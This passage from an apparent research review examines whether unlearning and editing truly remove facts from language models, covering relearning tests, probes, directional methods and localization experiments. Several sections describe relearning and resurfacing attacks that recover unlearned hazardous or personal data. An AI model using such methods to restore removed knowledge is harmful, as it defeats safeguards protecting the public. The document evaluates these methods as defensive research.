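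Information added by the trained prompt probably doesn't explain the result in Gemma-2-9B. The held-out athletes' sports don't follow from those of the athletes used to train the prompt, and a prompt that favored one sport would be right only about a third of the time. Every edited model also faced the same kind of attack, so added information alone wouldn't account for the gap between 60% and 40%. A difference in learning rate doesn't account for it either, because for 64 athletes in this model the causal-tracing edit used a rate five times higher than the fact-lookup edit. The result still fits somewhat poorly with Guo and colleagues' explanation, since Gemma-2-9B is the model in which causal tracing gave high scores to some of the early lookup layers. Including them in the edit was apparently not enough to keep the old sports from coming back.

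## Whether the removed facts come back with retraining

Anyone who can download a model's weights can also train it further, so a fact that no prompt recovers might still come back after a little fine-tuning. Retraining can also help show whether an edit removed a fact or only suppressed it. If the weights still encode that LeBron James plays basketball, a small amount of training may be enough to make the model use that fact again. Training on "LeBron James plays basketball" is a poor test, though, because it teaches the model the fact whether or not the weights still encoded it.

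### The relearning test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by testing the model on removed facts that it was not retrained on. They split the forget set at random into two parts, T and V, and make the model unlearn both. Then they train it on T and measure its accuracy on V. That accuracy should recover if unlearning only taught the model to withhold answers of this kind, and should stay near chance if unlearning removed the facts.

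This works only if T gives no clues about V. Deeb and Roger define removal in a way that makes the requirement precise. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has removed the fact if and only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

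where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true answer had been 1949, the unlearned weights would have come out the same, apart from chance variation in training. Accuracy on V after retraining is a rough measure of the information that remains, and any fact in T that helps a model guess the answers in V would inflate it.

They checked this with a set of invented people who had random birth years. A model that had never seen any of these people was trained on T and then scored at most 31.2% on V, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

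The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, three unlearning methods and facts the model had learned in pretraining, such as the dates of twentieth-century events. Each run retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the 157 test questions after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that left other abilities mostly intact. This slightly overstates the recovery because the ratio doesn't subtract lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65%, a rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 57%, about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original model's score.

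Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found similar reversals with other models and methods. In Yi-6B, one version of gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. Retraining for one pass over the forget set brought it back to about 77%. They retrained and tested the model on the same data, so some of this recovery could be new learning. They also found that when forgetting resists retraining, the model's other abilities are usually badly damaged.

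Facts that a model learned in fine-tuning were easier to remove. For the invented birth years, two of Deeb and Roger's three methods had recovery rates below 35%, which is close to what guessing would give if the original model knew nearly all the answers. Tests on inserted facts may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is. The athlete and CounterFact facts are a harder test because the models learned them in pretraining.

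Deeb and Roger also ran an experiment that tests the argument against late edits. They taught a model the invented birth years with the second half of its layers frozen, until it scored 98%. Then they unlearned some of the birth years by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those years fell to 35%, while accuracy on other invented people stayed at 82%. Retraining on T raised accuracy on the unlearned years to 83%. The unlearning could not have erased anything from the first half, because it didn't change those layers. So an edit confined to late layers can hide individual facts and still be easy to reverse, which is consistent with Guo and colleagues' argument. The experiment doesn't test their other claim, that an edit to early layers would last.

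### Retraining the edited athletes

Guo and colleagues applied the relearning test to the models they had edited to assign a wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes. They retrained each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Retraining lasted 20 iterations and included the same kinds of retain loss and ordinary-text loss as the edit.

They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps each weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a correction to it:

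$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ is tall and thin, and $A$ is short and wide. The dimension they share, called the rank, limits how complex the correction can be. The rank here was 512, which is high for LoRA, and the corrections covered all linear layers. Retraining could therefore change every part of the model, including components the edit had not changed.

After retraining, the models edited with causal tracing gave the old sport for as many as 63% of the held-out athletes, whether the edits used the full causal-tracing set or the version restricted to MLPs. The models with fact-lookup edits did so for about 20%.

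These figures appear to be plain accuracies, although Guo and colleagues describe them as the share of forgotten information that retraining recovered. Guessing among three sports gives an accuracy of 33%. As with the multiple-choice scores, a model that recalls the old sport for a share $k$ of the athletes and guesses for a share $g$ scores $k + g/3$. A score of 63% requires $k$ to be at least 44%, even if the model guesses for all the other athletes. The fact-lookup score of 20% is compatible with no recovery, because a model with $k = 0$ would get that score by guessing for 60% of the athletes and giving the new sport for the other 40%.

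However, the edit gives a clue to the true sport. Each athlete's new sport is one of the two wrong ones, so a model that has stored "baseball" for LeBron James could in principle rule out baseball. If retraining taught the model to avoid the stored sport and choose evenly between the other two, it would score 50% even if it retained none of the original facts. Twenty iterations are probably too few to learn such a rule, and 63% is above 50% anyway. Choosing each new sport at random from all three, including the true one, would have removed the clue.

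### How much the small samples matter

Each model was tested on only 8 or 32 held-out athletes. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ athletes is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which gives these values in percentage points:

| Held-out athletes | At 20% accuracy | At 63% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 17 |
| 32 | 7 | 9 |

With eight athletes, one answer changes the score by 12.5 points, so a single small run is weak evidence. The published figures are averages over three models and, presumably, both sizes of forget set. If the six results are independent, the standard error of the average is about 5 points for a score of 20% and 6 points for a score of 63%. The 43-point gap between fact lookup and causal tracing would then be about six times its standard error.

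The results are probably not fully independent, since all three models may have been tested on the same athletes, and some athletes may be easier to recover than others. In the worst case, where the three models' results match for every athlete, the standard error of the gap rises to about 12 points. The gap is still more than three times that, so the choice of held-out athletes is unlikely to explain it. These calculations leave out variation between training runs, which could add error. Deeb and Roger had 314 test answers for each result, which kept their margin of error below about 5.5 points.

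### Other edits that resisted retraining

The large gap is between fact lookup and causal tracing. Guo and colleagues say in their appendix that fact lookup was still the best set, but that four baselines were "competitive": the whole model, all MLPs, random components and random MLPs. Under the same assumption of independence, two edits scoring around 20–30% would have to differ by about 14 points for the difference to be statistically clear, so the test is too small to show that fact lookup is better than a baseline with a similar score.

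The results for random MLPs are the hardest to reconcile with the argument that edits resist retraining because they change the lookup layers. The lookup layers for sports make up six of the 28 layers in Gemma-7B, seven of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and seven of 32 in Llama-3-8B. A random set with the same number of MLPs would contain only 1.2 to 1.5 of them on average, so training it should have worked poorly. Instead, it worked nearly as well as training the lookup layers and much better than training the MLPs chosen by causal tracing. All three sets had the same learning rate and number of MLPs, so neither explains the difference.

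The results therefore fit the claim that causal tracing picks components that are easy to repair. They don't show that the lookup layers are better to edit than an arbitrary group of MLPs.

A model's resistance to retraining isn't enough to establish that the facts were removed. In the same athlete task, only the fact-lookup edit carried over well to multiple-choice questions, so the old sports were probably still available in at least some of the models edited at random. Yet retraining those models on half of the athletes did little to bring back the sports of the other half.

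Deeb and Roger anticipate this possibility. If an unlearning method hides each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on T may undo the hiding for T and leave V hidden. The way gradients work suggests how this could happen. For a linear layer with input $x$, output $y = Wx$ and loss $\mathcal{L}$,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i}\, x_j$$

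Retraining can therefore change a weight only if its input $x_j$ is active on the retraining data. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) use this in *Distance Is Not Enough* to explain why some edits survive retraining on unrelated text. By the same reasoning, if an edit works through neurons that respond to Tim Duncan but not to LeBron James, retraining on LeBron James will mostly leave it in place, whether the edit erased Duncan's sport or only added something that cancels it. Edits to the lookup layers may well act on athletes one by one, and the relearning test is least able to distinguish erasing from cancelling for edits of that kind.

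Guo and colleagues reported a clearer advantage for the fact-lookup edit in October. They retrained the edited models on two athletes for ten iterations, with a LoRA rank of 64. When the edit had changed 16 athletes' sport to golf, retraining restored much of the accuracy on all 16 in every model except the one with the fact-lookup edit. But this was the weaker version of the task, in which all the athletes shared one new sport, and several of the other edits had left many of the old answers in place before any retraining. When the task was to forget the 16 sports without a replacement, accuracy stayed near the guessing rate after retraining for both the fact-lookup edit and the whole-model edit.

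### Whole sports and CounterFact

When Guo and colleagues changed a model's answer to golf for every player of one sport, retraining on half of those players restored the old answer for 100% of the other half, whichever components the edit had changed. They don't count this as a failure, because the facts aren't independent. A model that had never known any basketball players could learn from the first half that the missing sport is basketball. If it still knew who plays baseball and football, it could then identify the remaining basketball players by elimination.

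In an October test where models were trained to forget basketball, the model with the fact-lookup edit resisted retraining the most, while the other models regained the rest of the forget set within a few iterations. The test used only two players, so it measured how quickly the sport returned. Deeb and Roger object to tests of relearning speed because such tests have no clear baseline. Without a model that never knew the facts for comparison, nobody can say how many retraining steps would count as evidence of removal.

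On CounterFact, by contrast, retraining on half of the edited facts recovered no more than 7% of the other half after any edit, whether the facts had been edited all at once or in batches. The fact-lookup layers were the best or second-best set to edit, but the differences between sets were small. Guo and colleagues conclude that the retraining wasn't a strong enough test for these tasks.

Every edit passed this test, so it can't show which edits removed the facts. For example, the October edit based on attribution patching left the old answers almost intact in multiple-choice questions. If the December edit was similar, a recovery of 7% or less is very weak evidence about what remained in the weights. The figure also isn't comparable with the 20% for athletes, because guessing the sport is right a third of the time, while guessing an open-ended CounterFact answer is almost always wrong.

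The October experiment on CounterFact was somewhat more informative. Guo and colleagues retrained the model on all of the edited facts for 20 iterations, then tested it with multiple-choice questions. After fact-lookup, all-MLP and whole-model edits, the answers came back only weakly in that format, with the lowest result for fact lookup. If retraining had only uncovered hidden facts, the model should have been able to use them again in both formats. The weak transfer suggests that it was learning a new response to a familiar prompt. This supports the idea that those three edits had removed more, although the experiment again lacked a comparison model that had never known the facts.

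### Reading the old sport from the activations

Unlike retraining, probing does not change the model being examined. It tests for latent knowledge, which is information that can still be read from the model's activations even though the model no longer gives the answer. When Guo and colleagues probed for the edited athletes' sports, they found the old sport least often after fact-lookup edits. They used one probe per sport at each layer and took the highest-scoring sport as the reading, so a reading could match the athlete's old sport, the new one or neither.

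After a fact-lookup edit, the share of readings that matched the old sport fell fairly steadily across layers to zero, as the share that matched the new sport rose to 100%. After the other edits, the new sport replaced the old one only in later layers. This is the pattern to expect if the model still looks up "basketball" and a later component changes it to "baseball".

The models differed in ways the averages don't show. In Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, training only the fact-lookup layers gave the steadiest probe readings and the best results in the early layers. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model, all MLPs or random MLPs did about as well. Random MLPs are therefore competitive in one of the three models here too, although a random set of seven MLPs in a 42-layer model would usually include only one lookup layer. After attribution patching in Gemma-2-9B, the probes read the old sport with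 100% accuracy across many layers.

A probe that finds the old sport doesn't show that the model can still use it. A probe that fails is even harder to interpret, for three reasons:

- The probe learns how the model represents the sports of unedited athletes. If the edit moved an athlete's old sport into another direction, or into a pattern that a weighted sum can't read, the probe would miss it.
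- A match rate near zero for the old sport is below chance, so it shows that the new sport has taken its place. That is the aim of an edit but not of unlearning.
- Activations contain only what the model computed for one prompt. The weights may hold information that the prompt didn't bring out.

Deeb and Roger give an example of the last problem. RMU, a common unlearning method, disturbs a model's internal activations when the text is about a hazardous subject. Probes on RMU models perform poorly, but people have still extracted the removed information by changing the prompt, so it must still have been in the weights.

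*Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2024) looks for traces of knowledge in the MLP weights themselves. According to Guo and colleagues, it found that existing unlearning methods left such traces behind and that attackers could exploit them. Training the MLPs that contained the traces didn't solve the problem either, except with oracle localization, where the experimenters supply the true storage location. This suggests that choosing MLPs near the stored fact doesn't guarantee that fact-lookup training will erase it. Guo and colleagues checked activations after their edits but did not look for traces in the weights.

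### Choosing directions instead of components

Work from 2026 offers a different explanation of why unlearned facts return, one that doesn't depend on which layers an edit changes. A layer's activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others. Principal component analysis finds these directions and ranks them by variance. High-variance directions tend to encode what many texts have in common, such as being about viruses, while low-variance directions tend to encode more specific content.

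Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tracked how activations in Llama-3.1-8B moved along each direction. Unlearning mostly changed the high-variance directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Using a linear approximation of training, they estimate that after $T$ steps of retraining, the share of the change that is reversed along direction $k$ is

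$$R_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If 90% of the change has been reversed along one direction, only about 2% has been reversed along a direction with a hundredth of its variance. The reason resembles the argument about extraction heads. Retraining on a few facts repairs whatever those facts share with the others, but it has little effect on what is specific to each one.

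Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the high-variance directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that training focuses on the remaining directions. Xiao and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, using the split into T and V. The table shows accuracy on V for one unlearning loss, MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of MLP layers away from their original values. CIR is an earlier method that filters common directions out of the gradients.

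| Method | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, retrained | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| With MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| With CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 64.0% on the biology questions. With both methods, the biology score stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing, and MMLU fell by less than one point. But MCU adds little on its own, and most of the improvement comes from CIR.

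The choice of directions seems to matter. On the cybersecurity questions, removing random directions led to a score of 37.6% after retraining, while removing the same number of high-variance directions led to 31.6%. The results are also sensitive to details. When Xiao and colleagues stopped treating the average activation as a separate direction, the biology score after retraining rose to 35.4%, which is worse than using CIR without MCU.

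*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) applies a similar idea to the weight updates. It computes the gradient for each MLP on the forget set and finds the gradient's 512 strongest directions. It then multiplies the part of the update along direction $i$ by $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the strength of direction $i$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the strength of the weakest of the 512, so the update shrinks most along the strongest directions. Finally, it changes the weights in a single step.

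The researchers give direct evidence that retraining and ordinary unlearning act on the same directions. They analysed high-variance directions in one Llama layer. Of the weight change within those directions, the top 50 accounted for 34% in simulated retraining, 33–41% in four standard unlearning methods, and only about 6% in RepSelect.

They then retrained the unlearned models for ten epochs on related material that didn't overlap with the test questions, and recorded the worst result at any point. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability per token of the correct biology answers rose only from 0.017 to 0.033. Across three models and five datasets, the drop in answer probability that remained after retraining was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best of five older methods (median 10).

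Those ratios are partly a result of how strict the comparison was. Sondej and colleagues stopped each method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount. By then, the older methods had removed hardly any hazardous knowledge, so the ratios for that knowledge divide RepSelect's drop by a number close to zero. The main scores also average the ten best of 30 tuning runs, although the median run gives the same ranking. RepSelect's effect was less durable when it was used to remove a tendency to give answers that encourage animal abuse. The probability of a harmful answer rose from 0.128 to 0.178 after retraining.

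Chen and colleagues look at individual weights. Their work bears on the concern that some fact-lookup edits last longer only because a higher learning rate moved the weights further. They give each weight $W_{ij}$ a score for how much it matters to the forget set:

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{f}}{x_j^{r} + \epsilon}$$

Here $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ measure how active the weight's input is on the forget set and the retain set, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A matching score $R_{ij}$ swaps the two sets. If $D$ contains the squared change in each weight, their measure of an edit is

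$$\mathrm{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

which is high when the edit changes weights that matter to the forget set and spares those that matter to the retain set.

Across 30 unlearned models, FRAG had a rank correlation of −0.78 with how much retraining recovered, compared with −0.36 for the total distance the weights had moved. Without the models made by the researchers' own pruning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. The distance an edit moves the weights is therefore a poor predictor of whether the edit will last, so step size is a less likely explanation for fact lookup's results. But the forgotten facts were about invented authors, and the models had learned them in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found that facts learned that way can be easier to remove. FRAG is also much better at distinguishing sparse edits from dense ones than dense edits from each other, and localized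 fine-tuning is dense within the layers it changes.

The pruning method deletes weights with high forget scores and low retain scores. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions was 42.9% after pruning and 41.7% after retraining on other data. With RMU, retraining raised accuracy from 47.9% to 55.2%. But pruning reduced MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 66.8%, a much larger drop than with the other methods.

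RepSelect makes unlearning durable by filtering the updates to MLPs throughout the network, without first locating where a fact enters the residual stream. This weakens the case that unlearning must target particular layers to last, at least for hazardous knowledge. Neither RepSelect's comparison nor MCU's includes fact-lookup training, so the result doesn't show that fact-lookup training is worse. One could also combine the two approaches by training only the lookup layers and filtering out the high-variance directions within them.

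## Whether updating the right parameters matters

Fact-lookup training is one of many methods that find where a model stores something and then train only that part. All of them assume that changing the right parameters works better than changing others. Several groups have tested this assumption, some by deciding in advance where a model would store a fact, and their results conflict.

### Editing the wrong layer

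Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case against the assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew and ran causal tracing on each one separately. They then used ROME, Meng and colleagues' editing method, to insert a false answer at one layer at a time. They scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in probability it achieved:

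$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}$$

Edits did not score higher at layers where tracing found a strong effect for the fact being edited, as they should if the best place to edit a fact is the layer that stores it. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

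The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from that one layer. Scores this close to the maximum also leave little variation for tracing to explain. But the result held when they measured success on paraphrases and neighbouring facts, and when they used a different dataset, model or tracing method. They also tried four methods on each of four other editing tasks, one of which only lowers the probability of the right answer, as unlearning does. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

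Tracing did best on a task designed to resemble it, in which the edit makes the model give the right answer even though noise hides the subject. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle MLP worked better than using the tracing results to choose where to edit.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact because one layer can override what five or ten others have contributed. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They acknowledge that this would be surprising, because later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones.

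### Guo and colleagues' reply

Guo and colleagues agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing. In their own experiments, using it to choose which parts of the model to train often worked no better than training the whole model. They attribute this to output tracing and argue that targeting the fact-lookup layers avoids the problem.

The two groups mostly measured different things, though. Hase and colleagues mainly checked whether the model gives the new answer to the original prompt. Guo and colleagues also found hardly any difference between localizations on that measure, including fact lookup. Fact lookup did better in their tests with multiple-choice questions, retraining and probes, none of which Hase and colleagues tried. Guo and colleagues' reply is therefore about whether an edit lasts, which the 2023 experiments by Hase and colleagues don't settle.

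The 2023 comparison was also stricter in one respect, because it tested whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit that fact, while Guo and colleagues choose one set of layers for all the facts in a task. Causal tracing also looks better by this looser standard. Its results, averaged over many facts, led Meng and colleagues to the early-to-middle layers, and ROME scores 99% at layer 6. A method's average results can therefore point to a good layer even if its results for a single fact don't show where to edit that fact, and this might also be true of fact lookup.

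### The depth explanation

Guo and colleagues' fact-lookup training may work well simply because it trains early MLPs, whether or not those MLPs store the fact. This would fit the advice to always edit an early-to-middle MLP. Their lookup layers for sports facts all fall between layers 2 and 8, and ROME and MEMIT edit the 28-layer GPT-J between layers 4 and 9. On CounterFact, the lookup MLPs in Gemma-2-9B are all in the first 18 of its 42 layers.

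Every later component reads the residual stream, whatever the format of the question. Suppose a group of MLPs that didn't originally supply LeBron James's sport learns to write "baseball" at his name and to cancel "basketball". As long as those MLPs come before the extraction stage, the edit would plausibly carry over to multiple choice.

The missing control is an equally large set of early MLPs that the localization method did not select. For CounterFact, the lookup set contains eleven of the first 22 MLPs in Gemma-2-9B. The other eleven, in layers 0–2, 6, 11–13 and 18–21, could serve as the control. They have the same number of parameters and a similar average depth (11.2, compared with 9.8 for the lookup set). If training them gave equally durable edits, depth would be the better explanation. The comparison would be imperfect because layers 0–2 probably help to join the parts of names,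 and some of layers 18–21 may belong to the extraction mechanism.

For athletes, the lookup layers are adjacent, so no other group of layers is at the same depth. The nearest substitute in Gemma-7B would be the next six layers, 8 to 13. If those layers come before extraction and the depth explanation is right, training them should work nearly as well on multiple choice. Retraining might still restore the old sport more easily, because the original lookup weights would be intact.

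Guo and colleagues' comparison with random MLPs can't separate the two explanations, because the random MLPs are spread over the whole depth of the model and so differ from the lookup layers in both depth and function. Training all the MLPs can't separate them either, because it changes the early layers and the lookup layers together.

Work on other unlearning tasks suggests that early layers have no general advantage. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) tested this on facts in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. Training only layers 1 to 4 lowered a measure of remaining knowledge from 5.80 to 4.80 and general utility from 2.90 to 2.05. Training just two late layers lowered remaining knowledge to 1.90 and left utility almost unchanged. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) found middle and late layers especially useful for unlearning toxic language in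 Llama-3.1-8B.

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) describes an experiment on image classifiers that more directly addresses what remains inside the model. Training only the early weights was as effective as training late weights at making the models stop naming a class. But on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, probes could still recognize the class afterwards, so training the early weights is not enough by itself to remove latent knowledge. This weakens the depth explanation somewhat, although an image class is quite different from an athlete's sport.

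### Facts planted in known weights

A localization method fails either because it finds the wrong parameters or because updating the right ones doesn't help. Lee and colleagues separated these possibilities by choosing which parameters stored the facts.

Lee and colleagues first tested existing localization methods on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, using 10% of it as the forget set. Three methods each picked the 10% of value vectors that seemed most relevant to the forget set, and the researchers trained only those. A value vector is the part of an MLP neuron that holds its content. In both Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, training a random 10% instead gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention.

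To measure the trade-off, they used extraction strength. If an answer $y$ has $|y|$ tokens and the model needs to see the first $k$ of them before it can complete the rest exactly, then

$$\mathrm{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}$$

A good result is low extraction strength on the forget set and high extraction strength on the retain set. A single test could favor a method whose training happened to stop at a convenient moment, so the comparison used mixtures of the original and unlearned models' weights in 21 proportions. The results trace a curve from no forgetting to nearly complete forgetting, and the area under it summarizes the trade-off. The random set had an area of 0.529 in Llama, against 0.491 to 0.525 for the three methods, and 0.582 in OLMo, against 0.508 to 0.542.

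The differences in Llama are small. In two of three follow-up tests, a method called WAGLE had a slightly larger area than random choice, but it did worse than random choice in all three on a second measure, which compares how well models have forgotten when each has lost 5% of its general utility.

The controlled experiment had three steps:

1. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the retain set only, which gave them their gold standard.
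2. They picked a random 10% of the model's value vectors and trained the model on the forget set, changing only those vectors. Everything the model learned from the forget set was therefore in a known place.
3. They unlearned the forget set twice, once by training the same vectors (oracle localization) and once by training a different random 10%.

They repeated this with five random seeds and four unlearning losses: RMU, negative preference optimization (NPO), WGA, which is a weighted form of gradient ascent, and DPO, which trains the model to prefer answers like "I don't know". The table shows the average area under the curve.

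| Loss | Llama, random | Llama, oracle | OLMo, random | OLMo, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

Knowing the true storage location made no visible difference. The oracle did better in nine of the 16 comparisons across both measures, and every p-value was above 0.3. High p-values don't prove equality, especially with only five seeds, but the averages in these comparisons never differed by more than 0.007, while changing the loss moved the result by as much as 0.2. A smaller test on invented personal records had a similar result, with an area of 0.482 for the oracle and 0.473 for the random set.

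One possible objection is that these losses depend only on the model's final output, so training may not benefit from updating the right parameters. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a more direct loss that trains each MLP layer's output to match the gold-standard model's. Training the random vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as training the true ones.

### How other weights can undo a fact

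This is less mysterious given that an MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of value vectors. Let $T$ be the vectors that learned the forget set. If training changed each of them by $\Delta v_i$, then on input $x$ it changed the layer's output by

$$\delta(x) = \sum_{i \in T} m_i(x)\, \Delta v_i$$

A different set $R$ in the same layer can undo this if training finds changes $\Delta v_j$ such that

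$$\sum_{j \in R} m_j(x)\, \Delta v_j \approx -\delta(x)$$

for the inputs in the forget set. That is possible if enough neurons in $R$ are active on those inputs, in sufficiently different patterns. The layer's output is then what it would have been without the fact, but the fact is still in the weights of $T$, next to something that cancels it.

Lee and colleagues drew both sets from the entire model, so each contained about 10% of the vectors in every layer and could change the residual stream at the same depths. Their experiment shows that it hardly matters which neurons one trains within the layers, at least for the trade-off they measured. It doesn't compare early layers with late ones, or lookup with extraction, which limits how the result applies to fact lookup. A set confined to late layers could not cancel the fact where it enters the stream.

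They also did no retraining after unlearning. If cancelling a fact is more fragile than erasing it, their measurements could have missed the difference.

### Personal data in a known mask

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted facts in known weights of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and tested whether the facts came back after unlearning. The facts were the email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers of 1,200 invented people. The researchers divided these people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the individual weights in most of the network. During continued pretraining, text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the available weights. Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set, so the weights that unlearning should target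 made up about 15% of the available ones.

They define localization precision as the probability that a random weight inside the forget mask shows stronger signs of targeted change than a random weight outside it. A score of 0.5 means that unlearning targeted weights inside the mask no more than those outside it. On email addresses in the 1B model, SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO that can train the whole network, scored 0.515. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which select components before updating them, scored 0.500. An oracle scored 0.915, as expected, because it could train only the weights in the mask.

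The low scores may be due to LACUNA's random masks rather than to the methods. A weight's gradient depends on its input and on the error at its output, and only indirectly on whether that weight learned the fact. Since Boglioni and colleagues chose the masked weights at random, weights inside and outside a mask should receive gradients of about the same size. A method that selects whole layers or neurons can't match such a mask either, because the mask is spread about evenly across layers. LACUNA therefore can't show whether the lookup layers are the right ones to update.

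Its more important test is a resurfacing attack. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on other people's data, which the model had memorized and not been made to forget. They then prompted the model 200 times about each of the 100 people in the forget set and counted the people whose data it revealed at least once. For email addresses, the oracle leaked the least, SimNPO leaked somewhat more, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large part of the forget set. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust.

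The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. For phone and license numbers, SimNPO was just as resistant as the oracle, despite a precision close to 0.5. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers at all from the 7B model, also with a precision of 0.500. And for email addresses, SimNPO had forgotten less to begin with. This table shows the percentage of answer tokens that each model still predicted correctly before the attack:

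| Data | SimNPO, 1B | Oracle, 1B | SimNPO, 7B | Oracle, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 17.7 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| Birth city | 6.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Phone number | 1.7 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 11.0 |
| Driver's license | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

SimNPO matched the oracle's resistance on the two kinds of data it had almost completely forgotten. Its extra leakage of email addresses could therefore come from incomplete forgetting rather than from updating the wrong parameters.

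Boglioni and colleagues also didn't run a random-mask control, so LACUNA doesn't isolate the effect of updating the right weights. The oracle trains about 15% of the weights with Gradient Difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. SimNPO uses a different loss and can change every weight, so the two methods differ in location, number of weights and loss. These differences also make the side effects hard to interpret. In the 7B model, MMLU scores fell by 25 to 31 points with SimNPO and by at most 1.5 points with the oracle. A random-mask control would apply Gradient Difference to an equally large random set of weights outside the true mask.

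### Random controls with the same loss

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of choosing MLP neurons, including random choice, using the same loss and the same number of weights for each. Their score subtracts damage to other abilities from the amount of forgetting. On a version of TOFU, random choice ranked third with both NPO and SimNPO, which agrees with Lee and colleagues. On LACUNA's 7B model, random choice ranked ninth with NPO and last with SimNPO.

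Localization can beat random choice on planted personal data, but the better methods probably hadn't found the planted weights. Qian and colleagues selected whole columns of MLP weight matrices, and about 15% of the thousands of weights in any column belong to the forget mask. The successful methods must have had some other advantage, such as selecting neurons that were more active on the relevant prompts. The rankings also depended heavily on the loss, since the best method with NPO was eighth with SimNPO.

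In an experiment similar to the one on GPT-J, Qian and colleagues planted invented facts in Qwen2.5-7B, using either the model's own weights or an added LoRA module. Their storage score distinguished the two locations very well, reaching 0.98 on the same kind of scale as LACUNA's precision. But unlearning through LoRA worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, so the true storage location was the better place to unlearn for only 17. That is about the number expected if each location held half the facts and LoRA was nearly always better. As in Hase and colleagues' experiments, one location was easier to edit regardless of where the fact was stored. Qian and colleagues did not test whether the facts came back after retraining.

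### How the results fit together

Lee and colleagues matched the loss, the learning rate, the number of weights and the depth, and found that updating the weights where a fact is stored, rather than others, didn't affect the trade-off between forgetting and retention. Boglioni and colleagues measured recovery and found that updating the storage weights helped in some cases, but they didn't match the other conditions. Both results can be correct. If training changes weights elsewhere to cancel a fact, the model may behave as if the fact were gone, and only retraining would reveal that it is still stored.

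Deeb and Roger's experiment with frozen layers supports the idea that updating the right parameters matters, since most of the planted birth years came back when unlearning had changed only layers that didn't store them. Chen and colleagues found that an update's location predicts how durable the unlearning is better than its size does, but the weights their score favors may not be the ones that learned the facts.

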